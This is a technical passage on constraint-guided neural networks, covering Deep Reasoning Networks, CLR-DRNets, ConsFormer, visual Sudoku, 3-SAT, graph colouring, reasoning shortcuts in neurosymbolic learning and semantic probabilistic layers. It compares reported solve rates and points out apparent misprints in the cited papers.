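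The checker should be an ordinary program rather than another network. *Designing Logic Tensor Networks for Visual Sudoku puzzle classification* (Morra, Azzari and colleagues, 2023) describes a network trained to decide from images whether a filled 4×4 grid was valid. It scored 0.52 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. Another branch of the same network read the individual digits, and applying the Sudoku rules to its readings scored 0.85. The paper also reports that training sometimes failed because of an unlucky random start. Another version averaged 0.83 over ten splits of the data, with a standard deviation of 0.18, so a single run can be misleading.

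If a repair step follows the network, readers need the solve rate before repair to judge what the network learned, and the rate after repair to know what the user receives. The clique decoder in the previous section produced valid cliques even from random probabilities, so a rate of 100% after repair doesn't show whether the penalty worked.

The test set should include both familiar and harder instances. *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (2026) describes two networks that solved every training puzzle in a difficult Sudoku benchmark but less than 73% of the held-out ones. A third network became less accurate on held-out puzzles late in training, so its result depends on when training stops. The size of the test set also matters, because a network that solves all 1,000 test puzzles could still have a true failure rate as high as 0.3% (at 95% confidence). That may be too high for a constraint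 that must always hold.

### Why digit accuracy misleads

Digit accuracy is a poor guide to how many whole puzzles are correct, as the overlapping handwritten Sudokus of Chen and colleagues show. Each puzzle has 16 cells with two digits per cell, so a correct answer requires 32 correct digits. The test used 10,000 puzzles. The last column of the table below is the digit accuracy raised to the power of 32, which is the share of correct puzzles we would expect if errors were independent. All figures are in percent.

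| | Digits correct | Puzzles correct | Expected if errors are independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| CapsuleNet | 88.46 | 2.01 | 2.0 |
| ResNet-110 | 91.44 | 76.40 | 5.7 |
| Deep Reasoning Networks, no constraint penalties | 90.43 | 20.06 | 4.0 |
| Deep Reasoning Networks | 99.99 | 99.92 | 99.7 |
| Deep Reasoning Networks with restarts | 100.00 | 100.00 | 100.0 |

Deep Reasoning Networks had no labels for these images, unlike CapsuleNet and ResNet, which are image classifiers trained on labelled digits. Without the constraint penalties, Deep Reasoning Networks read nine out of ten digits correctly but only a fifth of the puzzles. With the penalties, they read 9,992 of the 10,000 puzzles correctly. The constraints help because a digit that is hard to read in one cell is often easy to infer from the other cells in its row, column or block.

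CapsuleNet's result is almost exactly what independent errors would produce. ResNet's figures are hard to reconcile. If its errors were independent, it would need a digit accuracy of about 99.2%, rather than the printed 91.44%, to get 76.40% of puzzles right. If both printed figures are right, failed puzzles would average about 12 wrong digits out of 32, which is odd for a network that reads each cell separately. The 91.44% may be a misprint.

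Deep Reasoning Networks misread about 32 digits in the eight puzzles that failed, an average of four per puzzle, though rounding means the average could be anywhere from two to six. Four is the smallest number of cells in which two valid 4×4 grids can differ, so some of these failures may be valid grids with the wrong digits.

### Searching on the test instances

Chen and colleagues also tested their method on 10,000 ordinary 9×9 Sudokus with 24 to 32 clues and 10,000 random 3-SAT problems known to have a solution. The SAT problems had 4.3 clauses per variable, the ratio at which random problems are hardest. The program lowered the penalties on the same instances it was scored on, so the solve rates measure how well it searches, not how well it would do on new problems.

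The table below gives the solve rates in percent. With restarts, the program runs again on any instances it has not solved.

| | One run | With restarts | Best supervised network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9×9 Sudoku | 99.5 | 99.8 | 99.6 |
| 3-SAT, 30 variables, 129 clauses | 81.0 | 99.0 | 78.9 |
| 3-SAT, 100 variables, 430 clauses | 34.7 | 77.9 | 31.4 |

On Sudoku, Deep Reasoning Networks beat a supervised recurrent relational network by 0.2 percentage points, and only when they used restarts. The supervised network took a day to train but then completed the test in one minute, while Deep Reasoning Networks needed an hour of search. The supervised network was also tested on puzzles that were not in its training data.

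The 3-SAT solve rate fell from 81.0% to 34.7%, but the larger assignments may have been only slightly worse clause by clause. If clauses failed independently, these solve rates would correspond to satisfying 99.84% and 99.75% of the clauses. This estimate is rough because clauses share variables, but it shows how a tiny change in the satisfaction rate can more than halve the solve rate.

Restarts become less effective as the easier instances are solved. On the largest problems, a single run took 17 minutes and solved 34.7% of instances. The version with restarts took two hours, enough time for seven full runs, and solved 77.9%. If each run had solved 34.7% of the remaining instances, seven runs would have solved 95% of the total. Chen and colleagues present these tests as a proof of concept and acknowledge that specialised SAT solvers can handle larger problems.

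### Curriculum and restarts on unseen puzzles

In visual Sudoku, the clues are handwritten, so a program has to read them before filling in the empty cells. The original Deep Reasoning Networks generalise poorly on this task. They solved 81% of unseen puzzles with about 36 clues and none with 17, the smallest number that can determine a unique solution.

Bai and colleagues attribute this to the original method having no trainable component for reasoning. Its rules appear only in the loss, so nothing learned about completing one puzzle carries over to the next. Their version, CLR-DRNets, adds a recurrent network that receives an 81×81 matrix showing which cells share a row, column or block. They trained it on the entropy penalties and a term for redrawing the images, without solved puzzles.

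For the 36-clue test, Bai and colleagues used a curriculum that started with 51-clue puzzles, then moved on to 46, 42, 36, 31, 25 and 20 clues, with 10,000 puzzles at each level. For the 17-clue test, they trained the reasoning network separately on 100,000 puzzles with 18 to 25 clues, using known digits instead of images.

Restarts take place at test time:

1. Save the 100 versions of the network that performed best on validation puzzles during training.
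2. Apply one version to the test puzzles and remove those it solves.
3. Adjust its parameters to lower the loss on the remaining puzzles, and repeat steps 2 and 3 up to ten times.
4. Continue with the next saved version.

A puzzle that remains unsolved therefore gets up to 1,000 additional optimisation steps. The procedure works because different versions solve different puzzles. Bai and colleagues noticed that overall accuracy rose smoothly during training, but the set of solved puzzles changed considerably. If two versions each solved half the puzzles independently, together they would solve three quarters.

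The results on visual Sudoku were as follows, in percent of puzzles solved.

| | About 36 clues | 17 clues |
|---|---|---|
| Deep Reasoning Networks | 81.0 | 0 |
| CLR-DRNets | 99.6 | 88.0 |
| SATNet, trained on solved puzzles | 63.2 | 0 |
| Digit classifier and SAT solver | 82.1 | 91.8 |
| Calibrated classifier and constraint solver | 99.6 | not tested |

The classifier reads 99.4% of digits correctly, so the chance of reading every clue correctly is about 81% for 36 clues and 90% for 17. These figures are close to the solve rates of the pipeline with a SAT solver, so nearly all of the pipeline's failures must come from misread clues. CLR-DRNets can use the rules to correct such mistakes, which is a large advantage when there are many clues. With 17 clues, there are fewer digits to misread and more cells to fill, so the exact solver does better.

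A constraint solver can also correct misread digits if it receives the classifier's probabilities instead of one guess per cell. With calibrated probabilities, this approach matched CLR-DRNets' 99.6%. The approach requires an efficient solver, but Sudoku has several.

Bai and colleagues also measured how much of the 17-clue result remained after they removed parts of the method. The share was 45.0% without restarts, 23.7% without the curriculum, and only 0.7% without either. These shares correspond to solving about 40%, 21% and 0.6% of all the test puzzles. More than half of the 88% therefore comes from additional optimisation on the test puzzles.

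The effect of the curriculum is less clear, because Bai and colleagues say they did not sort the training puzzles for the 17-clue test by difficulty, and they don't explain what they removed in that case. They also tested pairs of overlapping visual Sudokus, where restarts appear to matter much more with 25 clues than with 20. They say the opposite in their discussion, so the two rows of results may be swapped.

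With ordinary printed clues, CLR-DRNets solved 91.2% of 1,000 puzzles with 17 clues. A recurrent relational network trained on the solutions as well as the same puzzles solved 64%. Neither network was trained on any 17-clue puzzles.

### Thousands of small improvements

Xu and colleagues trained ConsFormer to improve a random assignment in a single step, using only count penalties and no solutions. To solve unseen puzzles at test time, they fed each output back in as the next input, thousands of times if necessary. In each step, the network could change only a random subset of the empty cells, on average half of them.

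They compared ConsFormer with networks trained on solved puzzles. The familiar test set has 1,000 puzzles with 31 to 42 clues, like those used for training, and the harder set has 18,000 puzzles with 17 to 34 clues. (Xu and colleagues label these ranges as numbers of missing cells, but having fewer missing cells would make the harder set easier. *Circular Predictive Coding Unlocks Effective Depth* (2026) gives 17 to 34 as the number of clues.) The solve rates below are in percent.

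| | Familiar | Harder |
|---|---|---|
| SATNet | 98.3 | 3.2 |
| Recurrent relational network | 99.8 | 28.6 |
| Recurrent Transformer | 100 | 32.9 |
| Recurrent Transformer, 2,000 steps | 97.7 | 14.0 |
| Energy diffusion | 99.4 | 62.1 |
| ConsFormer, 2,000 steps | 100 | 65.88 |
| ConsFormer, 10,000 steps | 100 | 77.74 |

The methods perform about equally on the familiar puzzles, but their results differ by more than 70 percentage points on the harder ones. With five times as many steps, ConsFormer left 22% of the puzzles unsolved, down from 34%. OR-Tools, Google's constraint solver, solved all the Sudokus.

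Graph colouring is a harder test, because OR-Tools cannot solve all of these problems within the ten seconds per graph that Xu and colleagues gave each method. ANYCSP is a graph neural network trained by reinforcement learning. Each set has 1,200 graphs, and the results are again in percent.

| | OR-Tools | ANYCSP | ConsFormer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 colours, 50 nodes | 83.08 | 79.17 | 81.00 |
| 5 colours, 100 nodes | 57.16 | 34.83 | 47.33 |
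| 10 colours, 100 nodes | 52.41 | 0 | 52.60 |
| 10 colours, 200 nodes | 10.25 | 0 | 11.92 |

ConsFormer was trained on the smaller graphs for each number of colours. With five colours, OR-Tools is ahead, especially on the larger graphs. With ten, the two are roughly equal, with ConsFormer ahead by about two graphs among the smaller ones and 20 among the larger.

The highest possible solve rate is unknown because some of the problems may have no solution. Xu and colleagues created each problem by colouring a graph with a simple greedy method and then usually asking for one colour fewer than the method had used.

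Xu and colleagues report that ConsFormer solves 100% of nurse scheduling problems, including those in a test set presented as harder. However, the listed settings for that set are the same as for the familiar one, with ten days, three shifts a day, three nurses per shift and ten nurses in total. They also describe the task as easy because each problem has many valid schedules. The result shows that ConsFormer can handle two kinds of rule at once, but not that it generalises to harder schedules.

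### What the gains come from

The best evidence that the penalties themselves help comes from the overlapping Sudokus. In two-hour runs, Chen and colleagues' method got 20.06% of the puzzles correct without the constraint penalties and 99.92% with them. But every cell in these puzzles already contains its digits, so the penalties only had to improve how accurately the method read them.

It is harder to say how much penalties help with empty cells. ConsFormer has no other training signal, so it cannot be trained without them. It beats the networks trained on solutions, but it also differs from them in architecture and number of steps. Its lead over energy diffusion after 2,000 steps is less than four percentage points.

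A Sudoku penalty is of little use if the network has no information about which cells share a row, column or block. Xu and colleagues trained versions of ConsFormer on the same penalty but gave them different information about each cell's position. After 1,000 steps, the version with no position information and the version that only numbered the cells from 1 to 81 both solved none of the familiar puzzles. Giving the row and column of each cell raised the solve rate to 99.9%. Letting each cell exchange information only with the cells in its row, column and block raised it to 99.8%.

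On graph colouring, a similar restriction helped with larger graphs. When ConsFormer could learn how much attention to give unconnected nodes, it solved 78.00% of the 50-node graphs but only 12.50% of the 100-node graphs. When it could exchange information only between connected nodes, it solved 75.67% and 52.25%.

Search at test time accounts for much of the remaining difference in solve rates. Restarts more than doubled the solve rate on the largest 3-SAT problems and on 17-clue visual Sudoku. But running a network for more steps doesn't always help. The Recurrent Transformer was trained to run for 32 steps, and running it for 2,000 reduced its solve rate on the harder puzzles from 32.9% to 14.0%.

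The solve rate also depends on how many cells can change in each step. When ConsFormer could change every cell, it quickly reached a solve rate of about 20% on familiar puzzles and then stopped improving. When it could change only a random half of the cells in each step, it solved nearly all the puzzles within 50 steps. Updating only some cells makes two duplicates less likely to switch to the same new digit at once, which can happen with straight-through rounding.

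Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Large Neighborhood Search meets Iterative Neural Constraint Heuristics*, kept ConsFormer's network and penalties but tried different ways of choosing which cells to change, such as picking those involved in violations or those where the network was least certain. They report substantial gains over the original. Choosing cells with some randomness worked better than always choosing the worst ones, because it made the search less repetitive. Giving each chosen cell its most likely digit worked better than sampling one.

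The same group found a similar pattern with diffusion models, which turn random noise into a solution step by step. *Blocked Gibbs meets Diffusion Transformers* (2026) reports that a standard diffusion model, which changes all variables slightly in every step, performed poorly. The group's own model, BloGDiT, revises large blocks of variables at first and smaller blocks later, and matches or outperforms earlier methods on Sudoku and graph colouring.

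Additional search can raise almost any solve rate, so methods need to be compared under the same search limit. *Scone* (2026), which compares several neural methods for graph colouring, gives ConsFormer and ANYCSP the same time per problem: five seconds for a Sudoku and up to 30 seconds for other graphs.

### Hard Sudoku in 2026

Many recent studies use Sudoku-Extreme, a benchmark of difficult 9×9 puzzles with 422,786 test instances. Networks that produce the whole answer in one pass solve almost none of these puzzles. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) trained several architectures with the same procedure and tested them on 500 of the puzzles. Two Transformers that repeatedly process their own output solved 51.4% and 48.4%, while an ordinary Transformer solved almost none. *Generative Recursive Reasoning* (2026) reports that direct prediction solved 0%.

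The program in *The Lagrangian Brain* (He and Wu, 2026) solved every puzzle in the test set, 99.99% of them within its computing budget. The best network trained by gradient descent had reached 98.75%. The program learns from 1,000 solved puzzles which combinations never occur, such as two 5s in the same row, and then searches for a grid without any of these combinations.

Each rule has a multiplier that grows while the current grid violates that rule. This resembles the Lagrangian method for setting penalty weights, except that the multipliers change the grid during the search instead of a network's parameters during training. With fixed weights, the search could stop at an invalid grid that is a local minimum, but the growing multipliers eventually force it to move on. One puzzle took 952 passes through the 81 cells. When He and Wu added a contradictory clue to it, two multipliers grew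 without limit, those for the row and the block that contained the contradiction.

The number of clues is only a rough guide to a puzzle's difficulty. *Circular Predictive Coding Unlocks Effective Depth* instead measures difficulty by how many rounds of simple deductions a reference solver needs, where each round fills in every cell that the current digits determine. The more rounds a puzzle required, the later the network usually solved it. A version that applies the same small network repeatedly solved 80% of the puzzles in its first stage and kept improving on hard ones until about the sixteenth stage. It was more accurate at every difficulty level than a network ten times its size.

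*Can Continuous-Time Diffusion Models Generate and Solve Globally Constrained Discrete Problems?* (Drozdova, 2026) notes that an earlier diffusion model designed for categorical outputs solved every puzzle in a hard 17-clue Sudoku benchmark, although difficult puzzles required a very large number of samples.

In her own study, she tested whether more general models can learn the rules from completed grids alone, without a penalty. She trained two kinds of network that turn random noise into a grid. A flow matching network learns how fast and in which direction each point should move. A score-based network learns the direction in which the data become more probable. The overview below gives the share of generated grids that satisfied every rule.

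| Method | Valid grids (%) |
|---|---|
| Flow matching, no added noise | 0.35 |
| Flow matching, noise added in each step | 0.48 |
| Score-based, noise added in each step | 26.4 |
| Score-based, DDIM sampler | 78.8 |
| Score-based, DDPM sampler | 83.6 |

The validity rate alone can be misleading. DDIM and DDPM are standard procedures for removing noise in a fixed number of steps. When Drozdova turned off the last source of randomness in DDIM, all 25,000 grids were valid but identical. With DDPM, every valid grid was different.

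Drozdova solved each puzzle by fixing the clues and generating batches of 512 grids until a checker found at least one valid grid. This worked for all 2,280 hard puzzles she tried. With DDPM, it took an average of 3.5 batches per puzzle, or about 1,800 complete grids and 1.8 million network evaluations. Most of the grids were invalid, so the perfect solve rate depends on the checker and the large number of attempts as much as on the network.

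Drozdova also examined whether the entropy of the cells could indicate how many rules a grid breaks. For one method, the correlation was −0.88, which she interprets as lower entropy going with fewer violations. A negative correlation means that lower entropy goes with more violations, so either the sign or the interpretation is wrong.

### Visual Sudoku in 2026

Recent results for visual Sudoku are often lower than the 99.6% that Bai and colleagues reported for CLR-DRNets in 2021, because the tasks are different. CLR-DRNets could keep optimising on any puzzle that remained unsolved, whereas *CASPER* (Konathala, Andolfi and Giunchiglia, 2026) adds a final layer to a network so that its output is always a valid grid, produced in a single pass. With this layer, 66% of the boards were correct, and the other 34% must have obeyed the rules but still been wrong. The best competing method that could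 handle problems of this size got 25% correct, measured without constraints. The 66% and 25% come from different systems, so the layer may not account for the whole gap.

Older results may also be too high, because the data released with SATNet contained a leak. *Where to Approximate in Neurosymbolic Inference?* corrects the leak before using the data. In the corrected version, the network sees the clues only as images and the training labels cover only the empty cells, so it has to learn to read the clues without labels for them.

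Some papers use the name "visual Sudoku" for the task of deciding whether a completely filled grid is valid, which involves no solving. *DPNL* (2026) reports an accuracy of 0.912 on 4×4 grids, slightly above the 0.898 of the best earlier method. These figures cannot be compared with solve rates, because the task has only two possible answers.

*MaxSAT-Based Feedback for Guiding Vision-Language Models in Sudoku* (2026) combines a general-purpose model with an exact solver. The model proposes digits from an image of the puzzle. The solver treats the Sudoku rules as hard constraints and the proposed digits as preferences, and identifies which digits conflict. The model then receives a description of the conflicts and an image with the cells highlighted, and tries again. The process ends when the grid is complete and consistent or when it reaches a set limit. A misread clue can still go unnoticed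 if it does not conflict with anything else.

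## Outputs that obey the rules and are still wrong

A solve rate of 100% shows that a network's outputs obey the rules, but not that they are correct. Suppose a network reads pictures of completed Sudokus and labels every 3 as a 7 and every 7 as a 3. Each row, column and block still contains nine different digits, so a program that checks only the rules accepts every grid.

### 362,880 ways to name nine digits

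The entropy pair can't detect this mistake, because entropy depends on the probabilities in a list and not on their order. Swapping the entries for 3 and 7 in every cell also swaps them in each group average, so neither the cell entropies nor the group entropies change. The same is true of any other reordering applied to every cell, and of the count penalty and the sum of products, which treat all digits alike. All 9! = 362,880 ways to name the digits therefore have the same penalty, although only one is right.

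If a network reads each cell separately and always gives the same digit the same name, it must give each digit a different name to keep solved grids valid. A solved row contains all nine digits, so giving two of them the same name would create a duplicate. A network that sees the whole grid could even ignore the picture and output the same valid grid every time.

If the output has to repeat the clues, a clue of 5 rules out every renaming of the digits that changes 5. Clues with eight different digits leave only the correct naming, because only one name remains for the ninth. If the clues include only seven, swapping the other two throughout a solution gives another solution. The entropy penalties don't require the output to repeat the clues, so the program has to fix those cells or add a loss term for them.

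In the overlapping handwritten Sudokus, no digit is given, and the two sets of four digits allow 24 × 24 = 576 ways to name the digits. Deep Reasoning Networks use the image decoder to choose among them. The decoder generates an image of each possible digit from the digit's name and a code for its shape. If the network labels a 3 as a 4, the decoder generates a 4, and the difference from the original image raises the reconstruction loss.

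The names therefore come from the decoder's training on 25,000 pictures of single digits, which Chen and colleagues describe as the only supervision in this task. Even without the Sudoku penalties, their 2020 version read 88.8% of the digits correctly, compared with an average of 25% for naming the digits in each set at random.

Bai and colleagues adapt the reconstruction to puzzles with empty cells. If e is the probability that a cell is empty, the weight of each digit in the redrawn picture is

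(1 − e) × its probability from the image + e × its probability from the reasoning network.

With e = 0.2 and probabilities of 0.6 and 0.9 for the digit 5, the weight is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.66. The rules can then help correct a doubtful reading, while the picture still determines which shape counts as a 5.

### Reasoning shortcuts

The same problem arises in many systems that combine networks with logic. A network first turns the input into concepts, such as the digits in two pictures, and a rule then turns the concepts into a label, such as their sum. The training data usually contain only the labels. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) defines a reasoning shortcut as a set of concept predictions that fits the training labels as well as possible but does not match the true concepts.

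In one example, a car must stop for pedestrians and red lights. A network that mistakes pedestrians for red lights still stops every time. If an engineer reuses it in an ambulance that is allowed to pass red lights in an emergency, the ambulance may fail to stop for pedestrians.

The overview *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* by Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025) gives an example from digit addition. The training set has two pairs of pictures: 4 and 5 with the sum 9, and 3 and 2 with the sum 5. The network reads each picture separately. If it reads 2 as 4, 3 as 1, 4 as 3 and 5 as 6, both sums are still correct, because 3 + 6 = 9 and 1 + 4 = 5. The mistake appears only with a new pair, such as 4 and 2, for which the network predicts 7 instead of 6.

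Ten ordered pairs of digits add up to 9 and six add up to 5, so 60 readings fit, and 59 of them are shortcuts. More information about each pair reduces the number of readings that fit.

| Labels for each pair | Readings that fit |
|---|---|
| Sum | 60 |
| Sum, and whether the first digit is larger | 15 |
| Sum and product | 4 |
| All three | 1 |

For these two pairs, the overview is wrong that the sum and product together leave only the correct reading, because neither changes when two digits trade places. Reading 4 as 5 and 5 as 4 still gives a sum of 9 and a product of 20. Two more sums, 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 3 = 8, would be enough without any products. The first determines the 5, and the other sums then determine the 4, the 3 and the 2.

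In general, a function α replaces each true combination of concepts with a predicted one. The number of shortcuts is the number of such functions for which the rule gives the correct label on every combination in the training data, minus one for the correct function. This count includes only shortcuts that always replace a given combination with the same one. For semantic loss and similar methods, the 2023 paper shows that mixtures of these shortcuts can fit the labels equally well.

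A training set that contains every combination of inputs can still allow shortcuts. Suppose the label is whether two bits differ. A network can map the four combinations of bits to combinations in 4⁴ = 256 ways, and 16 of these always give the correct label. One of the 16 reads the bits correctly, and the other 15 are shortcuts. If the network has to read each bit separately, the only shortcut left is swapping 0 and 1. If M combinations share a label, that label multiplies the number of mappings that give correct labels by Mᴹ. For the ten pairs of digits that add up to 9, this factor is ten billion.

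For larger problems, a tool called countrss estimates the number of reasoning shortcuts before training, assuming that the network extracts each concept separately. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) examines when the constraints allow only one interpretation of the concepts.

### Correct labels, wrong concepts

Shortcuts are common in practice. In the 2023 experiments, Marconato and colleagues trained networks on digit addition with all 100 pairs of digits, and kept 30 networks per method that fitted the labels almost perfectly. When the networks could read both pictures together, shortcuts affected 96.7% of those trained with DeepProbLog, 82.9% with semantic loss and all of those with Logic Tensor Networks, which use fuzzy logic. When the networks read each picture separately, there were no shortcuts. This is expected because the training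 set includes every digit paired with itself, and two identical digits with the sum 8 must both be 4s.

Reading each digit separately was not enough when some pairs were missing. In another test, the training set had only eight pairs of even digits and eight pairs of odd digits, so no sum included both an even and an odd digit. The networks could read even digits as odd ones and odd digits as even ones and still get the sums right, since 4 + 8 and 5 + 7 are both 12. The F1 scores were 85.1% for sums and 0.1% for digits with DeepProbLog, 99.3% and 0.2% with semantic loss, and 98.1% and 0.3% with Logic Tensor Networks. Guessing the digits would score much higher, so the networks must have misread them consistently.

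The gap was smaller but still large on BDD-OIA, a set of real driving scenes with 21 concepts, such as whether the road is clear, and four possible actions. DeepProbLog, which guarantees that its predictions satisfy the safety rules, had an F1 score of 71.4% for the actions and 39.4% for the concepts.

### Satisfying "if A then B" by denying A

A network can satisfy a rule of the form "if A then B" by never predicting A, because the rule is true whenever A is false.

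Take the rule that a car must stop if there is a pedestrian, and let a and b be the predicted probabilities of "pedestrian" and "stop". Under product logic, the truth value of the rule is 1 − a(1 − b), which is also the probability that semantic loss uses. At a = 0.3 and b = 0.05, the value is 0.715. Its derivative is −0.95 with respect to a and 0.3 with respect to b, so lowering the probability of a pedestrian increases the value faster than raising the probability of stopping.

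The imbalance is greater for the network's raw scores. If a separate sigmoid function converts each score into a probability, the gradient for A's score is (1 − a)/b times as large as the gradient for B's, which here is 0.7/0.05 = 14 times. A's score gets the larger gradient whenever a + b is less than 1. The Łukasiewicz version, min(1, 1 − a + b), has gradients of equal size for the two probabilities, but in this example the gradient for A's score is still 4.4 times as large as the gradient for B's.

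A network can satisfy the rule "if there is a pedestrian, stop" in every picture by never reporting a pedestrian, even if 5% of the pictures contain one. The satisfaction rate does not detect this error. A better measure is how often the car stops when a pedestrian is present.

Labels for A are the most reliable remedy. Another is to treat a as a constant when computing the gradient, so that training can only raise b, but then a network that wrongly detects a pedestrian learns to stop for no reason. A third is to make the rule work in both directions where that is correct. Suppose the car should stop if and only if there is a pedestrian or a red light. If the network detects neither, it predicts "go", which contradicts the label "stop". The network can still confuse pedestrians with red lights.

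### Does independence force overconfident answers?

A network that cannot determine which of several readings is right should ideally spread its probability across them. Researchers disagree about whether networks with independent outputs can do this.

Suppose exactly one of two switches must be on, and the input doesn't show which. Semantic loss is 0.693 at probabilities (½, ½) and zero only at (1, 0) and (0, 1), so training pushes the network toward one switch without evidence. Any gradual change from one of these solutions to the other passes through outputs with a higher loss.

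Van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2024), in *On the Independence Assumption in Neurosymbolic Learning*, prove more generally that such losses push independent outputs towards overconfidence. They also prove that the losses are hard to minimise because their minima are usually disconnected.

*Independence Is Not an Issue in Neurosymbolic AI*, the 2025 reply with the traffic-light example, attributes these conclusions to a non-standard semantic loss that omits negative examples (inputs for which the rule is known to fail). It also reports that the independence assumption helped training in its experiments by avoiding a winner-take-all effect. This effect occurred when models learned only that one of several answers was correct, and it gave nearly all the probability to a single answer.

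Van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2025) prove in *Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption* that independent outputs cannot represent uncertainty over certain combinations of concepts. If a network has such outputs, they therefore cannot indicate that it may have learned a shortcut.

Negative examples can still leave it unclear which symbol means 0 and which means 1. In the task of deciding whether two bits differ, the training set contains both equal and unequal pairs, but swapping 0 and 1 throughout still fits every label. For a picture of a 0 and a 1, a network that is unsure which reading is right should give (0, 1) and (1, 0) a probability of ½ each. If it instead predicts each bit independently with probability ½, all four combinations get a probability of ¼, and two of them produce the wrong label.

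The two sides are therefore partly answering different questions. As the traffic-light example illustrates, independent outputs are enough when the input is clear, but even then the labels may not determine what the concepts mean.

### How well the remedies work

Marconato and colleagues tested three remedies on the even and odd digits. One adds labels for concepts. Another reconstructs the image from the predicted digits. The third, much like the group term for Sudoku, raises the entropy of the average prediction so that the network uses all the digits. The F1 scores for the digits, in percent, were as follows.

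| | DeepProbLog | Semantic loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Reconstruction | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Entropy | 0.1 | 0.1 | 53.9 |
| Concept labels | 0.1 | 21.5 | 0.2 |
| Reconstruction and labels | 1.9 | 61.5 | 0.2 |
| Entropy and labels | 88.0 | 41.5 | 98.6 |
| All three | 96.2 | 47.2 | 98.5 |

No remedy was enough by itself, and the best combination depended on the method. Semantic loss benefited least from combining all three, probably because it uses a separate layer to predict the sum, which constrains the digit predictions less.

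Reconstruction works in Deep Reasoning Networks but failed here because this decoder learns together with the rest of the network and has no labelled digits. If the network labels every 4 as a 5, the decoder can learn to draw a 4 when it receives a 5. Marconato and colleagues prove that reconstruction prevents a network from merging two concepts but not from swapping them. Marconato and Teso (2023) had already discussed the limits of both reconstruction and concept labels in *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts*.

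On the driving scenes, concept labels raised the concept F1 score from 39.4% to 60.5% but lowered the action score from 71.4% to 68.2%. The entropy term alone raised the concept score to 48.1% and the action score to 72.1%.

Training on a second task can work better than any of these. On a small set of digit pairs, networks trained only on sums had a digit F1 score near zero. With DeepProbLog, training only on products gave 37.6%, and training on both gave 99.8%. However, it is hard to find a second task that rules out the remaining shortcuts.

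Prototypes require only a few labelled examples of each concept. The program averages the network's internal representations of these examples and assigns a new input to the concept with the nearest average. The overview by Marconato and colleagues reports a 2025 proof by Andolfi and Giunchiglia that one labelled example per concept can rule out as many shortcuts as full labelling if the concepts form separate clusters. *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026) objects that existing versions need a new hand-written loss for every task.

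Ensembles can reveal shortcuts, though they don't remove them. If two networks fit the labels equally well but one classifies a picture as 3 and the other as 4, at least one has learned a shortcut. Their average prediction is then (½, ½), with an entropy of 0.693 nats, even though each network assigns probability 1 to its own answer. Agreement doesn't rule out shortcuts, because all the networks in an ensemble may have learned the same one. BEARS, a method from 2024, uses this kind of uncertainty to detect shortcuts.

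An ensemble also avoids the restriction to independent outputs. If one network predicts (0, 1) and another predicts (1, 0), their average gives each combination a probability of ½, which no single network with independent outputs can do. NeSyDM, a method from 2026, instead uses a diffusion model to represent this uncertainty in a single system. With either method, additional labels are likely to be most useful for the uncertain concepts.

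## When a guarantee is needed: building the constraint into the network

A penalty makes violations less common, but it can't rule them out on a new input. If a single invalid output would be unacceptable, the rule has to be part of the step that produces the output. That step guarantees that the output obeys the rule even if training went badly, but it doesn't guarantee that the output is correct.

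### Giving invalid outputs probability zero

Semantic loss uses a circuit that adds up the probabilities of all valid outputs. Ahmed, Teso and colleagues (2022), in *Semantic Probabilistic Layers for Neuro-Symbolic Learning*, make this kind of circuit the last layer of the network. For an input x, the probability of an output y becomes

p(y | x) = q(y | x) · c(x, y) / Z(x),

where q is the network's own distribution, c is 1 for valid outputs and 0 for invalid ones, and Z is the total probability that q gives to valid outputs.

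In the earlier example, where exactly one of three variables must be true and the probabilities are (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), the total probability of the valid outputs, Z, is 0.684, so independent draws break the rule 31.6% of the time. The layer discards the invalid outputs, so no draw can break the rule. It then rescales the rest, which raises the probability that only the first variable is true from 0.648 to 0.947.

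Training then needs only the cross-entropy of the correct output, without a penalty weight. If the first output is correct, the cross-entropy is −log 0.947 = 0.054 with the layer and −log 0.648 = 0.434 without it. The difference of 0.380 is the semantic loss. Ordinary training on valid labels therefore already penalises probability on invalid outputs. The layer removes that part of the loss because such outputs can no longer occur.

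A layer that guarantees valid outputs can still be limited by an independence assumption. Suppose the rows 1 2 3 4 and 2 1 4 3 fit an input equally well. If q treats the cells as independent, every draw from the layer is a permutation, but half the draws are 1 2 4 3 or 2 1 3 4, which don't fit. Ahmed and colleagues therefore allow q to be a mixture of several distributions, each of which treats the cells as independent. A mixture of two can give each correct row a probability of ½.

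For large constraints, they keep q and c as separate circuits and multiply them, which takes time proportional to the product of their sizes. For smaller ones, they compile the formula into a single circuit and let the network set the probabilities of the choices at its OR gates. Finding the most probable output can require an approximation, which may return a less probable output but still a valid one.

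The experiments compared the layer with penalties, using the grid paths, sushi rankings and Warcraft maps from the section on logical formulas. The results are in percent.

| | Exact match | Labels correct | Rule satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid paths: semantic loss | 28.5 | 83.1 | 75.2 |
| Grid paths: with entropy of valid outputs | 30.1 | 83.0 | 91.6 |
| Grid paths: layer | 37.6 | 88.5 | 100 |
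| Sushi: semantic loss | 15.0 | 72.4 | 69.8 |
| Sushi: with entropy of valid outputs | 18.2 | 71.5 | 96.0 |
| Sushi: layer | 20.8 | 72.4 | 100 |
| Warcraft: semantic loss | 59.4 | 97.7 | 61.2 |
| Warcraft: layer | 78.2 | 96.3 | 100 |

The 75.2% for grid paths may be a copying error. The group's 2024 paper gives 69.9% for semantic loss alone and 75.2% for the version with ordinary entropy.

The layer helps most on Warcraft. With semantic loss, nearly all the valid paths were exact matches, but 38.8% of paths were invalid. The layer raised exact matches by 18.8 percentage points, about half the share that had been invalid. The paths that still differ from the label are valid, and Ahmed and colleagues report that their costs are very close to the lowest possible. On the sushi rankings, four out of five outputs are still wrong, because a person's missing preferences are hard to predict from the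 others.

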